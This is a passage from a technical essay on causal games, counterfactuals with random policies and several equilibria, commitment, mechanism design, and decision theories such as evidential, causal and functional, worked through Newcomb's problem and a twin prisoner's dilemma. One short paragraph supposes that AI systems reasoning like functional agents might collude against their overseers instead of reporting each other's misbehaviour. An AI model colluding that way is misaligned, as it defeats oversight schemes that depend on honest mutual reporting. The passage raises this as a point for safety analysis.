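The order of the stages can also matter. In one of their examples, the worker has another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that the worker doesn't know about. If we fix the worker's policy first, the firm has the advantage of responding to the worker's actual policy, even though it doesn't know about the offer that led to it. If we fix the firm's policy first, the worker has this advantage instead. The description of the situation doesn't determine which order is right.

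This problem doesn't arise if one agent sees everything the other sees and more, because it is then natural to fix the less informed agent's policy first. When each agent sees something the other doesn't, I think the modeller has to specify what each believes about the other's policy, as in the subjective games of Foxabbott and colleagues.

### Four primitive interventions

Mishra and colleagues build all interventions out of four types:

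1. Give an object-level variable a new distribution, possibly with new parents.
2. Change a mechanism variable. For a decision rule, this can mean setting the rule itself or replacing the rationality relation that determines it.
3. Add an object-level variable.
4. Remove an object-level variable.

Forcing the worker to go to university is an example of the first type, and the public lottery is an example of the second. The list includes the first type for convenience, although removing a variable and adding it again with a new distribution has the same effect.

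These interventions are provably sound and complete. Soundness means that each one turns a causal game into another causal game, with its own distributions and rationality relations. Completeness means that some combination of them can turn any causal game into any other. The proof of completeness adds every variable of the new game, removes every variable of the old one, and attaches the new rationality relations.

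Completeness usually means something stronger in causal inference. Pearl's do-calculus, for example, is complete because its rules can derive every causal effect that the graph and the observational data determine. The theorem about games guarantees that a program that can handle the four types can represent every intervention. It does not establish what anyone can learn from data, or provide a way to find a short list of changes that would have a desired effect.

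A change at the object level can also alter which mechanisms are relevant to a policy. In the job market, the worker's rule is relevant to the firm through the route $\tilde{E} \to E \leftarrow T \to U_F$. If workers had to choose before learning their temperament, the arrow $T \to E$ would be removed, and a degree would no longer be evidence of temperament. Under the test for subgame perfection, the arrow from the worker's rule to the hiring rule would disappear too.

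Fox uses this idea to measure how robust a dependence between two mechanisms is. He counts the variables that have an incoming arrow from another object-level variable on every route responsible for the dependence, and says this count is the minimum number of interventions needed to remove it. In this example the count is two (education and the firm's payoff), but one intervention is enough, since we can either remove $T \to E$ or make the firm indifferent to temperament, which removes $T \to U_F$. In other graphs, no single variable is on every route, so the count is zero, even though intervening on several variables together would remove the dependence. The correct minimum is the size of the smallest set of variables that includes at least one from each route.

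### Commitment

An agent in the game can intervene by committing to a policy before the others choose. Mishra and colleagues model this commitment as an intervention on the agent's decision rule. The intervention replaces the best-response relation, so the agent keeps to its policy even if another would now be better.

In Battle of the Sexes, suppose the first player publicly commits to the opera. We set $\tilde{D}_1 = 1$, and the second player's only best response is to go to the opera too. The first player gets 2, the highest payoff in the game. If the first player instead decides on the opera secretly, the second player's policy doesn't change. The first player might still get 2, but gets nothing if the couple's equilibrium was the football.

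Commitment can also make it worthwhile to choose an action that would otherwise be a mistake. Consider a game with a leader and a follower, with the leader's payoffs first:

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader: down** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets 1 more from up than from down, whatever the follower does. The leader therefore plays up in the only equilibrium, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to down, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader secretly switches to down, the follower still plays left and the leader gets 1.

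The leader can do better still by committing to a random policy. If the leader plays up with probability $\alpha$, the follower expects $\alpha$ from left and $2(1-\alpha)$ from right, and so prefers right when $\alpha$ is below $\tfrac{2}{3}$. The leader then gets $3 + \alpha$. At $\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$ the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets $\tfrac{11}{3}$ if the follower plays right but only $\tfrac{5}{3}$ if the follower plays left.

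The usual calculation of the best commitment assumes that an indifferent follower chooses the action the leader prefers, which gives the leader $\tfrac{11}{3}$. The leader can avoid relying on this assumption by choosing a slightly smaller $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.66$, the follower strictly prefers right, so the leader gets 3.66 on average.

### Designing the game

Mishra and colleagues also apply interventions to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested agents produce a desired result. In a causal game, new rules are interventions that the players know about. The designer compares the rational outcomes under each possible set of rules.

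Suppose a government wants the job market to sort hard workers from lazy ones, and half the workers are again hard-working. The market can't do this at present, because a job adds 5 to a lazy worker's payoff and a degree subtracts only 2, so lazy workers will get degrees if that is the only way to be hired. If the university makes its courses harder, so that a degree subtracts 6 from a lazy worker's payoff but still only 1 from a hard worker's, lazy workers will never go. There is then an equilibrium in which all the hard workers go to university and the firm hires only graduates. The firm's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the workers' average payoff is 2, because hard workers get 4 and lazy workers get 0.

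If the university made this change without telling anyone, the firm would gain nothing. In the case where everybody goes to university, lazy workers would still enroll and only find out afterwards how hard the courses were.

Even a public change doesn't guarantee that the agents reach the new equilibrium. There are still equilibria where nobody goes to university and where half of the hard workers go, and the firm gets 0.5 in both. The change improves the firm's best possible result but not its worst.

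The firm could solve this problem by publicly committing to hire only graduates. A hard worker would then get 4 from going to university, a lazy worker would get −1, and either would get 0 from staying away. The workers would have only one best response, and the firm would be sure of 1.5. The firm loses nothing by keeping the commitment, because hiring only graduates is its best response when only the hard workers go to university.

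## Counterfactuals when policies are random and equilibria are many

A counterfactual concerns a particular case in which we know part of what happened. Suppose the mouse chose right, slipped, ended up on the left and found no cheese. Would it have got the cheese if somebody had made it go left?

The first of Pearl's three steps is to update the noise. The slip means the noise term for the mouse's position was above 0.75, and the lack of cheese on the left means the cheese was on the right. The second step is to intervene by setting the mouse's choice to left. The third is to predict the outcome. The mouse slips again, this time to the right, and gets the cheese, so the answer is yes with certainty.

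This answer relies on a single noise term for slipping in either direction. If each direction had its own patch of ice, the probability of getting the cheese would be only 0.25.

The same problem arises with agents' policies, since an agent who randomises might have acted differently under a different policy. Agents also create a new problem when a game has several equilibria, because we have to consider both which one they were playing and which one they would have played after the change.

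### Structural causal games

Hammond and colleagues handle counterfactuals with structural causal games. In such a game, every variable has a noise term, and every variable except the decisions is a function of its parents and its noise. Once each decision has a function too, the game becomes a structural causal model (SCM). As in any SCM, nobody can observe the noise or intervene on it.

Rationality determines only the probabilities of an agent's actions. A best response might be to act half the time, but this doesn't specify which values of the noise lead to action. Hammond and colleagues consider letting each agent choose both a function and a distribution for its noise, but decide against it because a decision rule would no longer be just a conditional distribution, and because people could then intervene upstream of random variables, which SCMs rule out. In their version, the agent controls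 only the decision, and the modeller has to specify which function goes with each policy.

### Would the agent have acted at 0.6?

Suppose an agent's policy is to act with probability 0.5, and it did act. Would it have acted if its policy had been to act with probability 0.6?

Suppose the noise is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent acts whenever this number is at most the parameter $\theta$. If the agent acted at $\theta = 0.5$, the number was at most 0.5, so the agent would certainly also have acted at $\theta = 0.6$. Jørgensen and colleagues use functions of this form in Battle of the Sexes.

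Hammond and colleagues propose separate, independent noise for each policy and each observation. We can think of the noise as a long list of actions drawn in advance, with one entry for every combination of a policy $\pi$ and an observation $\mathrm{pa}_D$:

$$\Pr\big(E_D^{\pi,\,\mathrm{pa}_D} = d\big) = \pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

The agent looks up the entry for its actual policy and observation and takes the action listed there. Learning the entry for 0.5 gives us no information about the entry for 0.6, so the agent would have acted with probability 0.6.

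Other functions give other answers. Suppose that for $\theta \le 0.5$ the agent acts when the noise is at most $\theta$, and for larger $\theta$ it acts when the noise is above $1 - \theta$. It still acts with probability $\theta$. But an agent that acted at 0.5 would have acted at 0.6 only if its noise was between 0.4 and 0.5, which has probability 0.2 given that it acted at 0.5. No function can give a lower probability, because actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 must coincide at least 10% of the time. The two policies alone therefore allow any answer from 0.2 to 1.

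All these functions fit the definition of a parameterised SCM. Choosing a family of functions settles the question only by assumption. We could not test that assumption by watching the agent at 0.5 and then at 0.6, however many times, because we never see what it does under both policies on the same occasion.

With more than two actions, even simple families give different answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose a commuter walks with probability 0.3, takes the bus with 0.3, drives with 0.2 and cycles with 0.2. If the city had built a cycle lane, the probabilities would have been 0.1 for walking, 0.3 for the bus, 0.1 for driving and 0.5 for cycling. Today the commuter took the bus. What would they have done if there had been a cycle lane?

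One way to produce such a policy is to divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into a segment for each option and see where the noise falls. If the order is walk, bus, car, bicycle, today's noise was between 0.3 and 0.6. Under the other policy, a third of this range belongs to the bus, a third to the car and a third to the bicycle. Changing the order of the last two segments changes the answer, as do two other constructions:

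| How noise determines the choice | Walk | Bus | Car | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Segments: walk, bus, car, bicycle** | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Segments: walk, bus, bicycle, car** | 0% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| **Gumbel-max** | 0% | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| **Independent noise for each policy** | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |

The first row is odd because a third of today's bus journeys would have been car journeys with the cycle lane, even though the lane makes driving less likely and doesn't change the probability of taking the bus. Oberst and Sontag (2019) use a case like this in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to motivate a condition called counterfactual stability. This condition excludes a switch to another option unless that option has become more likely relative to the one actually taken.

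Their Gumbel-max construction satisfies the condition. Each option's score is the logarithm of its probability plus its own noise term from a Gumbel distribution (a standard distribution for the largest of many random values), and the agent picks the option with the highest score. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) models the random policies of several agents this way. With only two options, Gumbel-max gives the same counterfactuals as the threshold rule, so an agent that acted when its probability of acting was 0.5 would certainly have acted if the probability had been 0.6.

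### What could justify a choice of function

Stability is an appealing requirement, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes that later work found constructions other than Gumbel-max that satisfy it. Gumbel-max is the only possibility under the stronger assumption that the agent chooses by adding independent noise to each option's score and taking the highest. This assumption goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Because it concerns how the agent chooses, it needs evidence about the agent's workings as well as its behaviour.

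Stability is also usually an assumption, although *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) describes a class of models in which interventional data can confirm it.

In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom and colleagues (2021) take a more practical approach. They train functions from a family that includes Gumbel-max to meet a numerical criterion, such as low variance in the estimated effect of a treatment. This gives steadier estimates, but I don't see why the function that gives the lowest variance should be the one the agent uses.

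Hammond and colleagues argue that independent noise is the natural reading of a random policy. On this reading, the agent sees its situation and then draws an action, and a different situation or policy would have meant a separate draw. They propose this only for cases where we know nothing about how the agent randomises, and they say many other constructions would have the same properties.

A deeper argument comes from the long dispute between Pearl and Dawid about whether noise terms stand for anything real. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) agrees with Dawid that a model should contain only variables that correspond to something in the world. Beckers argues that in a causally complete model, one that leaves out no cause of any variable, what would happen to a variable under one setting of its causes must be independent of what would happen under another. If the two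 were correlated, something would have to connect them, and a complete model would already include it.

Beckers's earlier paper, *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), takes a similar approach to computing counterfactuals. A variable keeps its actual value if its causes keep theirs, and otherwise its value is drawn again. If we count the policy among the causes of an action, this rule gives the same answer as Hammond and colleagues, that the agent would have acted with probability 0.6.

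But most models of people are incomplete. Suppose a firm hires 90% of applicants who have a reference and 60% of those who don't. An applicant without a reference got the job. If the noise is independent between the two cases, there is a 10% chance that the firm would have rejected them with a reference. It's more likely that the firm liked something about the applicant that the model leaves out, and would have liked it just as much if they'd had a reference. In that case the threshold rule is closer to the truth.

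Independent noise also makes counterfactual probabilities change abruptly when the policy changes slightly. An agent that acted under a policy of acting with probability 0.5 would certainly have acted under that same policy, but would have acted with probability only 0.501 if its policy had been 0.501. That is reasonable for an agent that would have tossed a new coin, but not for one whose behaviour depends on its mood that day.

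If the agent is a computer program, we may be able to read its code to see how it randomises. If the code draws one random number and compares it with $\theta$, we can run it again with the same number and a $\theta$ of 0.6, and it will act. The random number is then a real variable, and Beckers's argument gives no reason to draw a new one. If nobody knows how an agent randomises, I would report the range from 0.2 to 1, or at least state the assumption behind a more precise answer.

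### The worker who stayed away

The second difficulty is that we may not know which equilibrium the agents are playing. Hammond and colleagues ask what payoff a worker in the job market who did not go to university would have received if they had gone. The firm doesn't know about this change, so everybody's policies stay the same. We only need to discard the equilibria that conflict with the evidence and carry out the three steps in each of the others.

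If everybody goes to university, there is no such worker, so we can discard those equilibria.

If nobody goes to university, we learn nothing about a worker's temperament from the fact that they stayed away. Their expected payoff had they got a degree is therefore the same as for a worker secretly forced to go, $5g - \tfrac{3}{2}$, where $g$ is the firm's probability of hiring a graduate and can be anything from 0 to 1.

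In the remaining equilibrium, half of the hard workers go. A quarter of all workers are then hard-working and stay away, while half are lazy and stay away, so a worker without a degree is hard-working with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The firm hires every graduate, which is worth 4 to a hard worker and 3 to a lazy one. The expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 = \tfrac{10}{3}$$

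The possible answers therefore fill the interval from $-\tfrac{3}{2}$ to $\tfrac{7}{2}$, which includes $\tfrac{10}{3}$. Hammond and colleagues give $\tfrac{7}{2}$ as the only answer, and the journal version has the same figure. That value is correct if nobody goes to university and the firm would still hire every graduate, but their equilibria also allow the other values, so giving it as the only answer appears to be a mistake. This doesn't affect their definition.

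Although the interval is wide, going to university would have made a worker who stayed away worse off on average in every equilibrium. Such a worker actually gets 5 on average if nobody goes, and 4 if half of the hard workers go.

More evidence can narrow the answer to a single number. Suppose we also learn that the firm rejected the worker. In the equilibria where nobody gets a degree, the firm never rejects anybody without one, so we must be in the equilibrium where half of the hard workers get degrees. The worker got 0, and would have got $\tfrac{10}{3}$ on average with a degree. Depending on how the firm randomises, we may also learn something about its noise from the rejection, but this doesn't affect the answer, because in this equilibrium the firm hires every graduate regardless of the noise.

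### Which equilibrium would have followed

If the agents know about the change, their policies may change too. Hammond and colleagues describe two principles for deciding how much of the actual equilibrium to carry over.

Under the simplicity principle, we recompute every policy. We still use the evidence to learn about the noise, but what we learned about the actual policies does not affect the new ones. Under the closest possible world principle, we keep as much of that knowledge as we can, so we recompute only the policies that the intervention can affect.

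Suppose the couple in Battle of the Sexes always go to the opera. A café beside the opera house takes 10 if they come together and nothing otherwise. Opening costs 4, so the café opens and makes a profit of 6. The couple don't care about the café. What would its profit have been if opening had cost 5 and everybody had known?

Keeping the couple's policies gives a profit of 5. Recomputing everything also allows the equilibrium in which they always go to the football and the one in which they randomise and meet at the opera only two times in nine. The café would stay closed and earn 0 in either case, so the answer becomes "0 or 5". This ignores our knowledge that the café's costs could not have made the couple go to the football.

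The simplicity principle gives the wrong answer even when nothing changes. If we ask what the profit would have been had opening cost 4, as it did, recomputing every policy gives "0 or 6", although we know that the profit was 6. Beckers points out that this violates a fundamental principle of causal inference, usually called consistency, that supposing something already true should leave the facts unchanged.

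Hammond and colleagues nevertheless adopt the simplicity principle, partly because it resembles earlier work on cyclic causal models. The alternative requires tracing the effects of an intervention through mechanisms that depend on each other in cycles and may have several possible responses, and they provide an algorithm for this. In their example of a publicly known change, workers who never go to university would instead always go. The choice of principle makes no difference here, because the firm has to respond to the workers' new rule under either one.

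Counterfactuals are harder when the intervention can affect every policy. Suppose the couple always go to the opera, and we ask what they would have done if the second player had valued an evening together at the football at 3 rather than 2. The change can affect the second player's policy, and through it the first player's. If we keep only the policies that the change cannot affect, we keep none, and football is possible again. But going to the opera is still an equilibrium, so keeping as much as possible could also mean keeping both players' policies of going to the opera.

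I think the answer depends on when we imagine the change. A couple who habitually go to the opera would probably keep going if the second player came to like football more. If the second player had liked football that much when they met, the couple might have settled on football instead. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the mechanised SCM cannot distinguish them.

Another option is to have the modeller specify what carries over to the counterfactual. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) uses a function that takes the actual state of the game, a player and a strategy, and returns the closest state in which the player uses that strategy. If the player is already using it, the closest state is the actual one, which guarantees consistency. Earlier work on counterfactuals in games assumed that the other players' strategies stay the same in the closest state, as they would if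 the player switched strategies secretly, but this function also allows them to differ.

Economists often use an equilibrium selection rule, which assigns a probability to each equilibrium. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) uses one rule for the original game and another for the game after a policy change. If a game has only one equilibrium, the rule must give it probability 1; otherwise, the game alone doesn't determine the rule.

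With two separate rules, we can predict how often couples would go to the opera after a change, but not what a particular couple would have done. Suppose half of all couples go to the opera before the change and half would go after it. These rates are the same whether every couple would keep its habit or every couple would switch, so the probability that a couple now at the opera would still have gone there can be anything from 0 to 1. Similarly, the policies 0.5 and 0.6 did not determine whether the same agent would have acted under both.

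## Decision theories as different operations on the policy

In the job market example, we worked out what would follow if somebody outside the game changed a worker's action or policy. An agent deciding what to do compares similar changes to its own behaviour. Philosophers disagree about how it should compare them, and the disagreement matters when somebody has already predicted the agent's choice or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice.

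*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents competing decision theories as different calculations on a mechanised graph. The theories differ in whether the agent conditions or intervenes, and in whether it does so on its action or its decision rule.

### Newcomb's problem

In the best-known example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box contains 1,000 dollars and an opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right 99% of the time puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

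Let $D$ be the agent's choice, $P$ the prediction and $U$ the payoff. The object-level arrows are $D \to U \leftarrow P$. There is no arrow from $D$ to $P$, because the prediction came first, and none from $P$ to $D$, because the agent can't see the prediction. The choice and the prediction still agree 99% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues explain this with an arrow between mechanisms, $\tilde{D} \to \tilde{P}$. The arrow means that an agent with a different decision rule would have faced a different prediction. Hammond and colleagues' causal games would not allow this arrow, since it doesn't lead into a decision rule. The decision rule here also has a probability distribution instead of a rationality relation, since the agent has not yet worked out what it will do.

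### Three calculations

Let $o$ stand for whatever the agent has observed. The three main theories tell the agent to maximise different quantities:

| Theory | Quantity |
|---|---|
| **Evidential** | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D = d,\, o]$ |
| **Causal** | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D = d),\, o]$ |
| **Functional** | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})]$ |

Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own action as a piece of news. Taking one box is evidence that it has a one-boxing rule, that the predictor recognised this, and that the million is there. The expected payoffs are

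$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

so the agent one-boxes. The predictor doesn't have to be this good. With these sums of money, any accuracy above 50.05% gives the same choice.

Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only the effects of its action. The intervention $do(D = d)$ removes the arrow from $\tilde{D}$ to $D$, so the action is no longer evidence about the rule or the prediction. If the million is there with probability $m$, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $1{,}000{,}000\,m$ and two-boxing has an expected payoff of $1{,}000{,}000\,m + 1{,}000$. The agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever $m$ is.

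Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the agent intervenes on its decision rule, which affects both its action and the prediction. The expected payoffs are again 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

The causal agent evaluates a post-policy intervention on itself, while the functional agent evaluates a pre-policy one. A best response agrees with causal decision theory because both hold the predictor's mechanism fixed. The functional agent reasons more like a leader who commits to a policy before a follower responds.

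Functional and evidential agents do the same thing here, but they act differently when something affects the agent's behaviour without being affected by it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. When they meet a kitten, 80% of infected agents pet it, compared with 20% of healthy ones. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of −10.

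Conditioning on the action gives −7 for petting the kitten and −2 for leaving it alone, because petting is evidence of infection. The evidential agent therefore leaves the kitten alone to avoid evidence that the agent is infected, even though petting is pleasant and harmless. Intervening on the action gives −4 for petting and −5 for leaving the kitten alone, because the action does not change who is infected, so the causal agent pets it. The functional agent does too, because intervening on the rule would not change who is infected either.

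### Transparent boxes

Now suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it. This adds an arrow from $P$ to $D$, and there are now four deterministic decision rules:

| If the million is there | If it isn't | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **One box** | Both boxes | 990,010 |
| **One box** | One box | 990,000 |
| **Both boxes** | Both boxes | 11,000 |
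| **Both boxes** | One box | 10,010 |

The functional agent adopts the first rule, so it takes one box when it sees the million. An evidential agent that sees the million already knows the contents, so its choice is no longer evidence about them. It compares 1,000,000 with 1,001,000 and takes both boxes. The causal agent also takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues list this result correctly in their table, but mistakenly write in one sentence that the causal agent takes one box.

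Either of these two agents would have committed to the first rule beforehand if it could. The functional agent gets the same result without committing, because it evaluates rules as if it had not yet seen the boxes. Being updateless, as decision theorists call this, requires both choosing a rule and ignoring the observation when evaluating it. If the agent chose a rule but still conditioned on the million being there, every rule that takes both boxes when the million is there would be worth 1,001,000, so the agent would two-box.

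### A twin in the next cell

The prisoner's dilemma with a twin shows that choosing a rule is not always enough. In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's version, police have arrested a woman and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Neither cares about the other. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the two are agents with identical source code.

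The evidential agent stays silent, since silence is evidence that the twin is silent too, and one year is better than five. The causal agent confesses. If the twin is silent with probability $q$, staying silent adds

$$q + 5(1 - q)$$

years to the agent's own sentence, which is at least one year whatever $q$ is.

The effect of an agent intervening on its decision rule $\tilde{D}$ depends on what the intervention means. Each twin's policy is compiled from the same source code $S$, so $S$ is a common cause of the agent's rule and the twin's rule $\tilde{T}$ ($\tilde{D} \leftarrow S \to \tilde{T}$). On a physical reading, the intervention changes the compiled policy on the agent's own machine. This does not affect the twin's rule, so the agent does best to confess.

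Functional decision theory uses a logical reading, on which the intervention changes what this code compiles to wherever anyone compiles it. The graph therefore has an arrow $\tilde{D} \to \tilde{T}$. The agent gets one year under a rule of silence and five under a rule of confessing, so it stays silent.

MacDermott and colleagues say that the physical and logical models of Newcomb's problem are the same, which is true if the predictor examines the agent itself. But a predictor that runs a copy of the agent's code is in the same position as the twin, so an arrow from $\tilde{D}$ to $\tilde{P}$ also needs the logical reading.

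AI systems will probably face situations that depend on their policies more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect their code. Several safety proposals rely on AI systems to report each other's misbehaviour, but systems that reason like functional agents might instead cooperate with each other against their overseers.

### Six theories

These examples vary two things separately. One is how the agent calculates expected utility: by conditioning, by a physical intervention, or by a logical one. The other is whether it is updateful, choosing an action in the light of its observations, or updateless. MacDermott and colleagues combine them into six theories:

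| Theory | Quantity | Newcomb | Transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D, o]$ | One box | Both | Silent |
| **Causal** | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D), o]$ | Both | Both | Confess |
| **Updateful functional** | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D), o]$, logical | One box | Both | Silent |
| **Updateless evidential** | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \tilde{D}]$ | One box | One box | Silent |
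| **Updateless causal** | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D})]$ | One box | One box | Confess |
| **Functional** | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D})]$, logical | One box | One box | Silent |

Updateful functional theory was new. Intuitively, its graph reverses the arrow between the decision and the rule, so choosing an action logically determines the rule.

The theories also need different evidence. An evidential agent can record what similar agents did and what they got. A causal agent needs a randomised trial that assigns actions to such agents in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. An updateless causal agent needs a trial that assigns decision rules before the predictor examines anyone. Nobody knows of a trial that would measure the effect of a logical intervention.

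For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory. It gives the same answers in all three problems and needs only observational data. The two theories seem to give different answers in cases like the parasite, where having a rule of petting kittens is evidence of infection but adopting the rule doesn't cause it. Some philosophers doubt that such problems are well defined.

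### Predictions an agent can falsify

Some versions of the transparent problem are badly stated: the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to one-box, but the problem doesn't specify what the agent will have seen. The predictor then cannot be 99% accurate about an agent who takes one box exactly when the million is missing, because every prediction it makes is wrong. If it expects one-boxing, it puts in the million and the agent takes both boxes. If it expects two-boxing, it leaves the million out and the agent takes one.

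The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids this by forbidding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead change what the predictor predicts, and propose as a general test that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on its decision. If the prediction depends on the decision and the agent sees the prediction, the graph has a cycle, $D \to P \to D$. Making the prediction depend on the rule removes the cycle and lets us combine any way of predicting from rules with any response to the prediction.

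The version in the table of four rules passes this test. An agent's rule includes what it would do on seeing the million, and that part of the rule is the same whether or not the million is there. The contrary agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, so the predictor leaves it out, and the prediction is correct.

The test covers statistical claims as well as causal ones. For the contrary agent, it is false that the million is there 99% of the time when the agent one-boxes and missing 99% of the time when it two-boxes.

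### When a policy is only a list of actions

Everitt and colleagues had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about policies. They proved that intervening on a causal agent's policy is the same as intervening on the agent's actions. Their agent alternates between acting and observing, in an environment whose hidden state can influence both. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full.

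They define an intervention on the policy $\pi$ from step $t$ to step $m$ as

$$do(\pi_{t:m}) := do\big(a_t = \pi(h_t),\, \ldots,\, a_m = \pi(h_m)\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the action at step $i$ and $h_i$ is everything that happened before it. Each of these interventions removes the arrows into one action. None of the actions is then evidence about the hidden state, and later actions can't affect earlier observations. The agent's prediction of its next observation therefore depends only on its next action. If the box is full with probability one half, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000, under either kind of intervention.

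MacDermott and colleagues calculate that the updateless causal agent expects 990,000 from one-boxing and 11,000 from two-boxing, because their graph puts a policy node upstream of the prediction. In the earlier paper, a policy is a list of actions that all come after the box is filled.

We can't tell from data on past choices which model is right. Suppose half of all agents one-box. In both models, 49.5% of cases are one-boxers with a full box, 49.5% are two-boxers with an empty one, and the two kinds of mismatch make up 0.5% each. The models differ only in what would change if the agent were different. The later one assumes that the rule the agent is now choosing is the one the predictor examined.

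Even in the earlier model, a causal agent can influence the prediction by acting before it. Suppose the agent can pay 300,000 for a contract that fines it 2,000 for two-boxing. If it signs before the prediction, it will be better off one-boxing. The predictor will expect this, and the agent will end up with 700,000. This is more than the 501,000 it expects without the contract, so it signs. An evidential agent expects 990,000 without the contract, so it refuses.

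For evidential agents, however, it matters whether they condition on an action or a policy, even without a policy node. In a longer version of the parasite example, the agent can first pay 4 to have a doctor remove any parasite. An agent who conditions only on its next action expects about −4.3 if it stays away, so it goes to the doctor. An agent who conditions on its whole policy also counts its plan not to pet any kitten it meets as evidence that it is healthy. It expects about −3.5 if it stays away, so it doesn't go.

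A correspondent in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) concludes from such cases that people fail to formalise problems that contain good predictors, and that their decision theories are not at fault. In the correspondent's view, standard methods give the right answer once somebody specifies the game properly. This view fits the arrow from $\tilde{D}$ to $\tilde{P}$ well, but it doesn't justify an arrow between twins.

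### What a logical intervention could mean

MacDermott and colleagues concede that there is no agreed formal theory of logical causation. We can imagine a program compiling differently everywhere, but they know of no way, even in principle, to find out what else would then be different.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why it is hard to suppose that a program gives a different output. A program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the twins' program outputs "confess", to suppose that it outputs "stay silent" is to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed, such as the program's answer to a different problem.

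Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who stays silent. This is an ordinary supposition, since such agents could exist. It is close to a physical intervention on $\tilde{D}$, and it is enough to change the prediction of a predictor who examines the agent, but it leaves the twin's rule unchanged.

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same program. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same on both, but they compute the same thing in different notations if the foreign sign means the reverse. Whether to draw an arrow between two machines would then depend on how we interpret their outputs.

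The decision theorist Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, argues that other theories cannot avoid the problem either. An evidential agent that is a computer program may be able to prove what it will do, and it then has to condition on actions it knows it won't take. Demski also points to simplified models in which an agent works out its options from what it can prove, so the suppositions are well defined. He accepts that there is no general account.

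*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) tries to do without one. The agent starts with the causal choice as its default. It then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision-making once inputs and outputs are relabelled, as the two calculators do. It tests each match by comparing code or searching for inputs on which the two processes differ. If a match probably holds and would be useful, the agent acts on it, allowing for the chance that it doesn't hold.

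In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the match holds with probability $r$, and that the other prisoner otherwise confesses. An agent that confesses serves five years in either case. An agent that stays silent serves $r + 10(1 - r)$ years on average, which is less than five if $r$ is above $\tfrac{5}{9}$. The agent needs a probability that the other prisoner will do the same as it does, but no theory of impossible worlds. The drawback is that agents who are better at finding matches will make different choices in the same situation than agents who are worse at it.

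This approach also covers another of MacAskill's cases, in which the predictor relies only on the fact that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Changing the agent's rule wouldn't change its nationality, so the model has no arrow from the rule to the prediction, and the agent takes both boxes. MacAskill counts this against functional decision theory, because most ways of predicting people are like this and one-boxing was supposed to be the theory's main attraction. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against such weak predictors. That seems right if the reason to one-box was that the prediction would change with the agent's rule, because here it wouldn't.

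Physical interventions also need some justification. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) describes an author whose data indicate that romance sells better than science fiction for writers with a similar sales record. Treating the choice of genre as an intervention predicts higher sales from romance. But that prediction may be wrong for this author, who may never have written a romance and may not write one well.

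Johnston and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can treat choices as interventions under certain conditions. Roughly, the data must record the results of other people taking every available action in every relevant circumstance. The data must also show a particular conditional independence, and the causal mechanisms must be independent of one another in a suitable sense. The last condition is doubtful when a predictor's mechanism depends on the agent's rule. Causal decision theory therefore also needs a justification for treating choices as interventions, which a trial could in principle provide.

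### Choosing a rule and choosing an act

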